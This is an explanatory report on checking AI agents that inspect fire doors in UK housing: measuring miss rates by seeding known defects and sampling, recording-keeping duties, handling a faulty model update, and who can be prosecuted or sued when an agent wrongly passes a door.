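### How reliable are human inspectors?

Human inspectors also miss many defects. For *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) had 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carry out ten inspection tasks on seven test bridges. According to FHWA's summary, inspectors correctly identified signs of cracking in only 3.9% of close-up weld inspections. When 22 teams surveyed a bridge deck for separated layers of concrete, only six came within five percentage points of the true percentage.

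*Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019), a later experiment at Purdue University, measured detection more directly. Thirty trained inspectors used a lift to examine steel specimens hung from a frame about 25 feet up. The painted specimens contained 70 known cracks. On average the inspectors found 65% of them, but the best found 86% and the worst 31%. They also reported an average of 90 nonexistent cracks each, ranging from 14 to 268. Inspectors who raised more false alarms did not find more real cracks, so an employer cannot assume that an overcautious inspector is safer.

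Even the best of these inspectors would have had only about one chance in 9,000 of finding 59 cracks out of 59, so an employer who demands that result from an agent is setting a much higher standard than these inspectors could meet. But fatigue cracks are far harder to see than a door standing ajar, so the figures are little help in estimating how well caretakers perform. The landlord should have caretakers and the agent judge the same doors and compare the results.

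A fair comparison also has to cover repeated visits. A caretaker who misses a random 20% of defects each quarter will find 99.8% of lasting defects within four rounds. An agent that misses 10% may miss the same doors every time because it sees nearly the same film, and in that case it would still have found only 90% after a year. Human errors repeat as well. All 30 of the Purdue inspectors missed the same three cracks, including one more than three inches long.

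Inspectors' results also vary when they review the pictures at a desk. In Campbell's *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, inspectors examined the same specimens with the help of drones, in four field inspections and 19 desk inspections, and their results varied widely.

Campbell and colleagues recommend that bridge inspectors pass a practical test, and their suggested pass marks would also suit an agent. The simplest is a flat detection rate, such as 70%. Others set higher rates for larger or more dangerous cracks, or also count false alarms. The landlord could likewise require a higher detection rate for fire doors on a building's only staircase.

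### Why a clean sample proves little

Suppose the agent passes its test and really finds 95% of defects. It flags 475 of the 500 defective doors and passes the other 25. If it raises no false alarms, it passes 9,525 doors in total, 25 of them wrongly.

The landlord has a caretaker retest 299 passed doors chosen at random. The landlord chose 299 because a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one defect if 1% of the passes are wrong. But only 0.26% are wrong, so the sample has only about a 54% chance (1 − 0.9974^299) of including any of the 25 broken doors. A 95% chance would require retesting nearly 1,100 doors, and the caretaker would still miss most of the 25.

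A clean sample is also easy to misread. If all 299 doors are sound, the landlord can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the agent's passes are wrong. But 1% of 9,525 passes is 95 doors, and an agent that flagged 475 defective doors and passed another 95 would have found only 83% of the defects. The sample measures the share of passes that are wrong, which depends partly on how rare defects are, so it doesn't measure the share of defects the agent misses.

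### Better ways to find missed defects

The landlord can measure the miss rate directly by seeding the agent's queue each month with films of doors that have known defects and counting how many the agent passes. Sixty seeded films give the landlord more information about missed defects than checking 299 random passes, and require far less walking. The landlord should use stored films or film a door in a workshop, since nobody should disable a working fire door for a test. It must also keep the results out of the real buildings' records.

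Seeded defects may be easier to find than natural ones. The Purdue researchers cut the cracks at rivet holes with a machine and grew the others by repeatedly loading the steel. Inspectors were about 16 percentage points less likely to find the grown cracks than machine-cut cracks of the same length. The cracks' location may also have contributed to this difference, but a landlord who seeds only obvious faults will overestimate how well the agent finds real ones.

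In a double inspection, a caretaker tests a group of doors without seeing the agent's results. Suppose the caretaker finds 40 defects among 1,000 doors and the agent finds 38 of them. This suggests that the agent finds 95% of defects, although with so few defects the landlord can be confident only that it finds at least about 85%. If the agent also found nine defects that the caretaker missed, the results help the landlord judge how reliable the caretaker is. Double inspection uses naturally occurring defects, but it needs many visits and cannot reveal a defect that both the caretaker and the agent miss.

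Risk-weighted sampling concentrates retests where a missed defect is most likely or most dangerous. If 15 of the 25 missed defects are among 1,000 old doors with worn hinges, retesting 299 of those doors gives a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. The landlord has to know, or guess correctly, which doors are riskier. These retests don't check the other doors, so a small random sample is still useful for finding problems nobody expected.

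The landlord would do best to seed films every month, run a double inspection before the agent starts and once a year after that, and spend the remaining visits on high-risk doors. If these checks suggest that the agent misses too many defects to be relied on for an escape route, a person has to test every door on that route.

### What chartered surveyors must do

Surveyors already have binding rules on much of this. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), a professional standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), has bound RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. It applies when an AI output materially affects a surveying service, for example by recommending which part of a building to investigate for a fault.

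A firm must keep a register of these systems, stating what each is for, when the firm first used it and when it will next review it. It must also keep a risk register and update it at least quarterly. The RICS standard lists four risks, including bias and wrong outputs, and requires the firm to record how likely each is, how serious it would be and how the firm will manage it. Samsami is therefore a little unfair to criticise RICS for not specifying what such a register should contain, although the standard does not set any limits.

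Before buying a system, the firm must ask the supplier in writing about matters such as the training data and the supplier's liability. It must also record the extent of any practical testing. On a literal reading, a firm that had done no testing could comply by recording that fact, though the record would reflect badly on the firm after an accident.

When a surveyor relies on an output, the firm must decide in writing whether the output is reliable enough for its purpose, and must state the firm's assumptions and concerns. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise this decision and accept responsibility for using the output. For automated or high-volume work, the firm does not normally need a decision on each output, but it must carry out "randomised dip samples" at regular intervals. *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement* (Sawhney, Storey and Bagust)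 stresses that the firm remains accountable for every output, including those it did not sample.

The RICS standard doesn't specify a sample size or an acceptable error rate. A firm that checked a random sample of 299 passes would probably comply, but could easily find none of the 25 broken doors. The firm should also add seeded defects, even though the standard doesn't call for them.

The standard does not bind a landlord that is not an RICS firm, but RICS expects judges to take its standards into account. A landlord could also sensibly ask any surveyor it hires for the register and the test results.

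### The digital record of a higher-risk building

For a higher-risk building in England, the accountable person must keep a digital record known as the golden thread. Build UK, a construction industry body, calls it the "single source of truth" about the building's safety.

Regulation 7 of *The Higher-Risk Buildings (Management of Safety Risks etc) (England) Regulations 2023* requires the information to be electronic, accurate, intelligible and secure from unauthorised access. Anyone changing it must follow procedures that record "the person who made the change" and the date. An agent is not a person in law, so an entry such as "updated by AI assistant" probably doesn't meet this requirement. The accountable person could perhaps name itself, but an investigator would learn little from that. A better entry would name the agent, its version and the employee who authorised it to make that kind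 of change.

*The Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.) (England) Regulations 2024* require the accountable person to keep records of planned maintenance and repairs for seven years, but only the most recent inspection report on a building safety risk. A landlord that deletes January's door inspection results when April's arrive may therefore comply. But if the version of the agent used in January turns out to have been faulty, the landlord can no longer tell which doors that version passed. Keeping inspection results for seven years as well would be sensible.

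### What an investigator would ask for

After a fire, an investigator will want to reconstruct what happened to one door on one day. The landlord should be able to produce these records for every result:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and settings | Whether the landlord had tested the version that judged the door |
| The original film, with its date and the caretaker's name | Whether the film showed the defect, and who was there |
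| The agent's output before anyone edited it | Whether the agent missed the defect or a person removed the warning |
| The reviewer's name, the files they opened and the time they spent | Whether anyone really checked the result |
| Any override, with the reason | Who changed the result and what they knew |
| The repair order, the completed work and the retest | Whether anyone fixed the door, and how long it took |

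The landlord has to capture these records at the time. It can't rely on asking the agent months later why it passed a door, especially if the supplier has since replaced the model. The agent should not have permission to edit or delete its own log.

The model version is the record a landlord is most likely to lack, because many suppliers run the software on their own servers and can change it without telling customers. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of each update and put a version number on each result.

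### When to retest and when to stop

An update can improve an agent overall and still make it worse at detecting one kind of defect. Before accepting an update, the landlord should run the old and new versions on the same stored films and have a person look at every door on which they disagree. The landlord should then repeat the test on known defects, including some new films in case the supplier has tuned the software to the old ones. The landlord should also retest when the cameras, instructions or make of door change.

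The landlord also needs a limit at which caretakers take over again, as the American railways have for track defects. With 60 seeded films a month, an agent that finds 95% of defects will miss three on average. If the limit is seven misses, that agent will reach it by chance in about 3% of months. An agent that has slipped to finding 85% will reach it in the first month about 82% of the time. A lower limit would catch the decline sooner but stop a good agent more often, which may be acceptable for an escape route.

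Some misses should lead to action whatever the monthly count. If the agent passes a door that plainly stands open, the landlord should find out why before the agent judges another door of that kind, and should recheck the agent's earlier passes of similar doors.

### A door that stayed ajar

In March, a resident of one of the landlord's nine-storey blocks reports that a staircase door, which the agent had marked as a pass in February, does not close fully into its frame.

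The landlord deals with the danger first. A caretaker confirms the fault, and a contractor replaces the self-closer that afternoon. Before anyone reruns the film, the landlord saves the original result and the reviewer's log, and tells the supplier not to change or delete anything. The landlord then stops the agent from approving doors, and caretakers judge them in person while the landlord looks for the cause.

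On Wednesday the overseer watches the film and sees that the caretaker stood on the hinge side, where the door hid most of the gap. The log shows that the supplier updated the model on 12 January. The earlier version flags the same film as unclear, but the new one passes it. Nobody retested the agent after the update.

The landlord now knows to doubt the 1,200 passes that the agent has given since 12 January to doors filmed from the hinge side. The landlord can run the earlier version on those films, but that version also misses some faults, so the results are used only to decide which doors to visit first. At five minutes a door, caretakers need 100 hours to retest all 1,200, and they start with buildings that have a single staircase.

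By Thursday they have found 11 more doors that do not close, four of them on the only staircase of the same nine-storey block. As the accountable person for that block, the landlord must report a fire or structural problem under the 2023 Regulations if, left unfixed, it would be likely to put a significant number of people at risk of death or serious injury. Four failed doors on the only escape route could well qualify. The landlord must notify the regulator as soon as reasonably practicable, without waiting for the other retests. It must send a full report within ten days, counting the day it learned of the problem, so by Saturday of the following week.

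The landlord corrects the building's record, with each change under the name of the employee who made it, and keeps the February results so that the error stays visible. It tells caretakers to film from the other side and adds hinge-side films of broken doors to the seeded set. The agent can start passing doors again once it meets the original pass mark on a fresh set of known defects, including films like the one it got wrong.

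## Who else can be prosecuted or sued

Even if a company is convicted over the work of an AI agent, prosecutors in Great Britain can also charge the overseer who approved a bad result, the director who bought the agent and sometimes the supplier. An injured person may also be able to sue the supplier. Contracts and insurance can change who pays the compensation, but they cannot change who is guilty, with one narrow exception for suppliers.

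### The overseer and other employees

Section 7 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employees at work to take reasonable care for their own safety and that of anyone their acts or omissions may affect. A breach carries up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. The prosecution must prove that the employee was careless, because section 40 reverses the burden of proof only for duties limited by what is practicable.

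Under section 36, anyone whose "act or default" causes someone else to commit an offence is guilty of the same offence, even if the other person is not charged. A prosecutor could use it against a freelance fire consultant who wrongly approved an agent's reports, although the consultant is not the company's employee. But section 36 applies only if the company committed an offence. If the company did everything reasonably practicable, the prosecutor would need another charge, such as section 7 for an employee.

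The Fire Safety Order applies to the six-storey block, and its Articles 23 and 32 contain similar rules on employees, people who cause another's offence, and company officers.

### When an overloaded reviewer is at fault

Suppose the property manager's only overseer, who has 67 seconds for each report, approves one that wrongly says a fire door closes. Reasonable care depends on what a careful person could do in the same job. With so little time and no access to the film of the door, a careful person might have approved the report too, so the approval alone would probably not breach section 7. The company is more obviously at fault for giving one person so many reports.

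The overseer's position is worse if a caretaker had warned that the agent kept passing broken self-closers, or if the photograph on the screen showed the door standing open, because workload does not explain ignoring either. Workload also does not excuse an overseer who signs a statement that they watched the film when they did not. That overseer may have knowingly made a false entry in a safety record.

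An overseer who has raised the problem is in a much stronger position. Regulation 14 of the 1999 Management Regulations requires employees to tell their employer about shortcomings in its safety arrangements that arise from their own work. A dated email saying "I can check 180 of these a week and you are sending me 2,000" does that, and is good evidence of reasonable care. But it would not excuse the overseer for then marking all 2,000 reports as checked, because other people would still rely on a false assurance. It would be safer to check the riskiest reports and mark the rest "not reviewed".

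Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer may not dismiss or punish a worker for a whistleblowing report that someone's safety is in danger, provided the worker reasonably believes that the report is true and that making it is in the public interest. This does not protect the overseer from prosecution.

### Directors and managers

Under section 37, a director, manager or similar officer is guilty of the company's offence if they consented to it, connived at it or caused it by neglect. An officer who knows about the breach consents by agreeing to it and connives by letting it happen. Neglect does not require knowledge. In *R v P Ltd* (2007), the Court of Appeal asked whether the circumstances should have prompted the officer to check that proper safety procedures were in place.

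"Manager" has a narrow meaning here. In *R v Boal* (1992), prosecutors had charged the assistant general manager of Foyles, a London bookshop, under an earlier fire safety law with similar wording. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions because the provision covered only people with real power to decide company policy. Someone who runs an agent in one building is therefore usually outside section 37, though section 7 still applies to them.

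Suppose a director buys an agent to check fire doors in 40 blocks after watching a sales demonstration, and nobody tests it on a door with a known fault. If the company then commits an offence, the prosecution must prove that the director knew about the breach or should have made further inquiries. A statement in the supplier's manual that the agent cannot assess self-closers would be strong evidence, as would the director's refusal of a safety adviser's request for a trial.

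In *Chargot*, Lord Hope said that a jury could infer neglect more easily when the officer directed or controlled the circumstances that created the risk. The director who chose the agent is therefore more exposed than the finance director who approved the budget. The agent's data can also count against the director. Pinsent Masons lawyers, writing for the British Safety Council, point out that a company with data predicting an incident will find it harder to deny knowing of the risk than one that collected none.

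A director who fails to test the agent personally is not necessarily guilty of neglect. A director who asked a competent head of safety to run a trial, and received a convincing report, has a good answer to an allegation of neglect even if the report was wrong.

### Manslaughter

If someone dies, prosecutors in England and Wales can also consider gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The leading case is *R v Adomako* (1994), in which an anaesthetist failed to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come loose. The prosecution must prove that:

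- the defendant owed the dead person a duty of care and breached it
- the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death, which was reasonably foreseeable at the time
- the breach caused the death
- the conduct was bad enough to be criminal

The risk of death will probably be the hardest part to prove against someone who relied on an agent. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist did not look at the right images of the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes. The images showed signs of fluid building up in his brain, which killed him about five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed the optometrist's conviction, holding that the jury had to judge the risk by what the optometrist knew at the time, not by what a proper examination would have revealed.

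By the same reasoning, an overseer who never watched the film of a fire door is not guilty of manslaughter just because the film showed the door standing open, and a director is not guilty just because a test would have exposed the agent's faults. The case would be much stronger against a director who knew that the agent was approving broken doors on a building's only staircase and left it running to save money. A director who should have looked but didn't can still be guilty of neglect under section 37.

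The company itself can be prosecuted under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 if a gross failure in how it managed its activities causes a death. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the failure. Senior managers would usually make the decision to replace every caretaker's round with an untested agent, so the prosecution's main difficulty would be proving that the failure was gross.

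### Suppliers in criminal law

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies to anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an "article for use at work". They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe when people at work use it, and must do whatever testing that requires. They must also tell customers what uses they designed or tested it for, and inform them if a serious risk later comes to light. A supplier that learns its latest update misses broken self-closers would therefore have to tell its customers, even if it corrects the fault in the next version.

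A member of the House of Lords asked the government how far section 6 covers AI software that controls physical things, designs articles or supports human decisions affecting safety. In its written answer, the Department for Work and Pensions said that the section "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software". The Act sets no specific tests, so the supplier has to develop tests sufficient to show its product is safe. The department did not deal with the three uses separately, which leaves some doubt about software that supports human decisions, the use that best describes an agent judging fire doors.

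A minister's answer does not bind a court, and the wording of the Act creates a further difficulty. According to Pinsent Masons' *Product regulations protecting workers*, an article for use at work means plant designed for people to use at work, or a component of it, and plant means machinery, equipment or appliances. Software inside an alarm panel easily counts as a component. An agent that a landlord reaches through a web browser fits the definition less easily, because the supplier keeps the program on its own servers and hands over no article. A prosecutor could compare the subscription to hiring a machine, since HSE says that section 6 covers equipment for hire, but a customer who hires a machine takes it away.

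Timing is also a problem, because section 6 requires the article to be safe while someone at work is using it, and a mistaken inspection pass in February may not hurt anyone until a fire in June.

A supplier that falls outside section 6 may still owe duties under section 3, as the supplier of Buncefield's safety switch did.

Section 6(8) is the exception that lets a supplier shift a criminal duty by contract. If the customer undertakes in writing to take specified steps sufficient to make the article safe, the undertaking relieves the supplier of its duty to make it safe, to the extent that this is reasonable. For example, a landlord might promise that a caretaker will push every door before anyone relies on the agent's result. A standard term such as "the customer is responsible for verifying all outputs" probably would not qualify, because it specifies no steps. Even a valid undertaking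 does not remove the supplier's duty to provide information.

### Is an AI agent "equipment"?

In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills*, a fitter was hammering a drift, a tapered metal bar used to knock out parts, when a chip flew off and blinded him in one eye. The manufacturer had carelessly made the steel too hard. The fitter's claim against his employer failed. He could still have sued the manufacturer, but an employee in his position may not be able to find it, or it may have gone out of business.

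The *Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969* removed that difficulty by letting the employee claim from the employer instead. According to Weightmans' *What constitutes equipment?*, the employer must have provided the equipment for its business, and a third party must be at least partly to blame for the defect. An employer that has to pay can try to recover the money from the third party.

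"Equipment" includes plant, machinery, vehicles, aircraft and clothing. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that there is little case law on the Act, but the House of Lords has read the word broadly. It held that equipment included a ship in *Coltman v Bibby Tankers* (1988) and a paving stone in *Knowles v Liverpool City Council* (1993).

Suppose a lift's built-in monitoring agent wrongly reports that the brake is sound, and the caretaker is hurt. The software is part of a machine, so the caretaker has a good argument under the Act. The claim is less certain if the agent runs on the supplier's servers and only sends reports, because both leading cases concerned physical objects. Even so, a court might well see little reason to treat two caretakers with the same injury differently. Either way, the caretaker would still have to prove that somebody was at fault for the defect, and an agent can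 make a mistake even when its developers took reasonable care. The Act protects only employees, so a resident with the same injury cannot use it.

### The new EU rules on defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving fault. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older commentary often gives 9 December, the date in the original text before the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it.

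The claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. Several of the rules would help a resident hurt after an agent wrongly passed a fire door:

- When the purpose of a product is to prevent damage, a court must take into account its failure to do so. The Directive gives a smoke alarm as an example, and an agent that looks for broken fire doors is similar.
- If the technology makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that they are likely. The court then presumes them, and the supplier can try to rebut the presumption. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works inside.
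- A supplier cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arrived later, in an update it controlled.
- The landlord's carelessness does not reduce what the supplier owes the resident.

The supplier might argue that its agent only produced information, which the Directive does not count as a product. That argument is plausible for a published guide to fire doors but weaker for an agent, because the claimant would allege that the software itself assessed a door wrongly. The supplier could also try to prove that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but it would struggle if showing the agent a few broken doors would have revealed the fault.

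Under the Directive, a landlord can also count as a manufacturer, because the term covers anyone who develops a product for their own use. A housing company that builds its own inspection agent could therefore be liable even if it was not at fault. If it buys an agent instead, it cannot claim under the Directive for a building that burns down, because only individuals can claim.

The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation and centre-right members opposed more regulation.

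### Reform in the United Kingdom

The new Directive does not apply in Great Britain, but Northern Ireland must adopt it under its post-Brexit trading arrangements, according to CMS's *Product Liability Reform in the UK*. If the six-storey block were in Belfast, a resident could therefore have a claim against the agent's supplier that a resident in Birmingham would not have.

Great Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which also makes producers liable without fault but was written with physical goods in mind. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025) calls it "no longer fit for purpose". The Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Its provisional proposals, listed on its *Product liability* page, include covering software and AI systems however the supplier delivers them, and letting courts presume a defect in some cases.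 The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. For now, a resident in England whose landlord used a web-based agent will probably have to prove that someone was negligent.

### The Taskforce's statement on AI harms

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published guidance on such claims, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The guidance is not law, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*, 2026).

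The Taskforce thinks existing law can deal with most claims. An employer can be vicariously liable for an overseer who uses an AI system negligently, but not for the system itself, because vicarious liability covers only the wrongs of another legal person. When an overseer is negligent, claimants will usually sue the employer because it is more likely to have insurance.

The final version covers non-delegable duties more fully. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), someone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes, even if they were not negligent in allowing its use. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and cannot avoid liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect. The care home with automated night-time checks probably could not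 avoid liability that way either, at least if the developer was careless.

Developers can be liable too. In the Taskforce's example of software that misreads medical scans, the developer may owe the patient a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. Wrongly passing a fire door based on a photograph is a similar error. The company that sells the inspection agent is more likely to be liable than the developer of the general-purpose model behind it, because the seller knows what customers will use it for. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. A vendor that advertises inspections with no human involvement may be increasing its own liability.

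A claimant will often struggle to show how the software went wrong. Mandagere explains that courts can view a claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's own breach caused the gap in it, for example if a developer failed to record inputs that it should have. The Taskforce also sees no reason in principle why a claimant could not rely on "material contribution". Under this rule, several parties can each be liable for contributing to one injury, even if the claimant cannot prove that any single breach was decisive. It might help a resident whose injury followed a careless update by the supplier, the landlord's failure to retest and a hasty approval by the overseer. But a negligence claim against the developer may not succeed if a reasonable programmer could not have predicted the failure.

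### What contracts and insurance can shift

Suppose a court orders the landlord to pay an injured resident £900,000, and the agent's supplier was partly to blame. The landlord can seek a contribution from the supplier, or full reimbursement if the contract includes an indemnity. But software suppliers often cap their liability, for example at one year's fees. If the cap is £60,000, the landlord or its insurer must pay the other £840,000, unless a court finds the cap unreasonable. The resident never agreed to the cap, so it does not limit a direct claim against the supplier.

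An employer cannot contract out of the *Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969*, because any agreement that tries to do so is void. A supplier also cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the new EU Directive.

Most employers in Great Britain must have at least £5 million of insurance against injuries to their employees. A landlord usually needs separate public liability cover for claims by residents and visitors. Before replacing caretakers' rounds with an AI agent, the landlord should check whether that policy excludes losses involving AI. When it takes out or renews the policy, it must also disclose anything that would influence the insurer's decision. A change in who checks the fire doors may well need to be disclosed, and if the insurer isn't told, it might refuse a claim or pay less.

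Insurance can also cover the cost of defending a prosecution, depending on the policy. It does not change who committed the offence, and English courts generally refuse to let an offender who was at fault recover a criminal fine from an insurer or supplier. Company law also prevents a company from indemnifying its directors against criminal fines. An overseer should also be wary of a manager who promises that the company will "take responsibility" for reports nobody has time to read, because the company may pay for a lawyer but the overseer would still have to serve any prison sentence.
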